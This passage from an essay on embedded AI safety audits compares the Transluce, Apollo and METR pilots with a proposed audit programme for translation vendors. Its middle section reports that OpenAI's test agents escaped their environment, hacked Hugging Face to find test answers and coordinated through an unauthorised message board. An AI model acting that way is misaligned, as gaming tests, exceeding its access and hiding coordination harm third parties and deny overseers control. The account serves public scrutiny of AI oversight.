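Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. The complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. The public version will list what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused.

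Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, so Apollo may need that right.

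A translation auditor could use the same right. If a vendor provided its logs but barred the auditor from publishing the number of medical requests in Somali, the auditor could at least report that the vendor had withheld that number. The auditor should also run the black-box tests outside any such agreement, so that the vendor has no control over the results.

### How independent are embedded evaluators?

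Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

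METR took no payment for its Anthropic assessment, although it used free access to the company's models, so the objection about money is weaker here than in Accenture's case. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR relies on Anthropic for the kind of access a bank examiner has by law. Still, METR was willing to report that most of its best evidence was missing, which suggests that it can criticise the company in public. Ties between auditors and companies would also be hard to avoid in translation, where many specialists have worked for Google or Microsoft or hope to.

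The number of staff limits how much such a team can audit. METR's report took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to answer one question about one company. The judges in the translation budget above would need about 22 person-weeks to cover three services in ten languages, twice.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. The companies had to approve the release of non-public information, but METR stated that no redactions were important to its conclusions except those noted in the report. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. Asking every company for the same access in the same period would also suit translation audits, because one vendor's refusal would stand out.

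### How can an agreed scope narrow a finding?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research investigate. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

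The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that this model had run 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had since shut down and quarantined the model, which may be a legitimate reason for refusing access.

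The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May and the activity continued after 13 July. They could therefore describe the attack in detail but had much less evidence about how the behaviour began. They received a much fuller set of data only near the end, and it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do. With well over a thousand long transcripts to read, they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity.

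They still learned that about 1,200 agents had worked together through the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had chosen both the investigators and the evidence, and an audit can answer the agreed question accurately while missing a more important one. If a translation vendor let an auditor examine only its Spanish medical translations from March, the auditor could truthfully report few errors while Somali patients were receiving translations with dangerous errors.

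Goyal and colleagues note that the breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical incidents narrowly. A register of translation failures would likewise need voluntary reports or a new rule.

### What are the objections to a programme?

Small vendors might struggle with the extra work. A black-box test requires little from them except a reply, but checking a few hundred disputed sentences within 30 days could take much of a small company's time and very little of Google's. Full audits by accredited firms would be far more expensive. The programme could reduce the burden by starting with the most widely used services and charging vendors in proportion to their sales. Exempting small vendors altogether would be risky, since a hospital's patients need accurate doses whatever the size of the company that translates them. Some small vendors might welcome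 a cheap way to show that they are better than Google in a particular language.

Trade secrets are a weak argument against black-box tests, which reveal nothing a customer couldn't see, but a stronger one against handing over training data or model weights. User logs may also contain private medical information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI tools summarise it. For translation, a vendor could often answer an auditor's questions with totals, such as the share of its English-to-Somali requests that mention a medicine. The auditor would have to take those totals on trust unless someone independent could check how the vendor calculated them.

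Vendors could also tune their systems to a regular test. Even with new sentences in every round, a vendor could concentrate on the ten languages and the kind of text that the programme covers. Patients would benefit from a service tuned to translate real discharge instructions safely, but languages outside the programme might get less attention than before. To counter this, the programme could test a few extra languages each year and announce them only after it had collected the translations.
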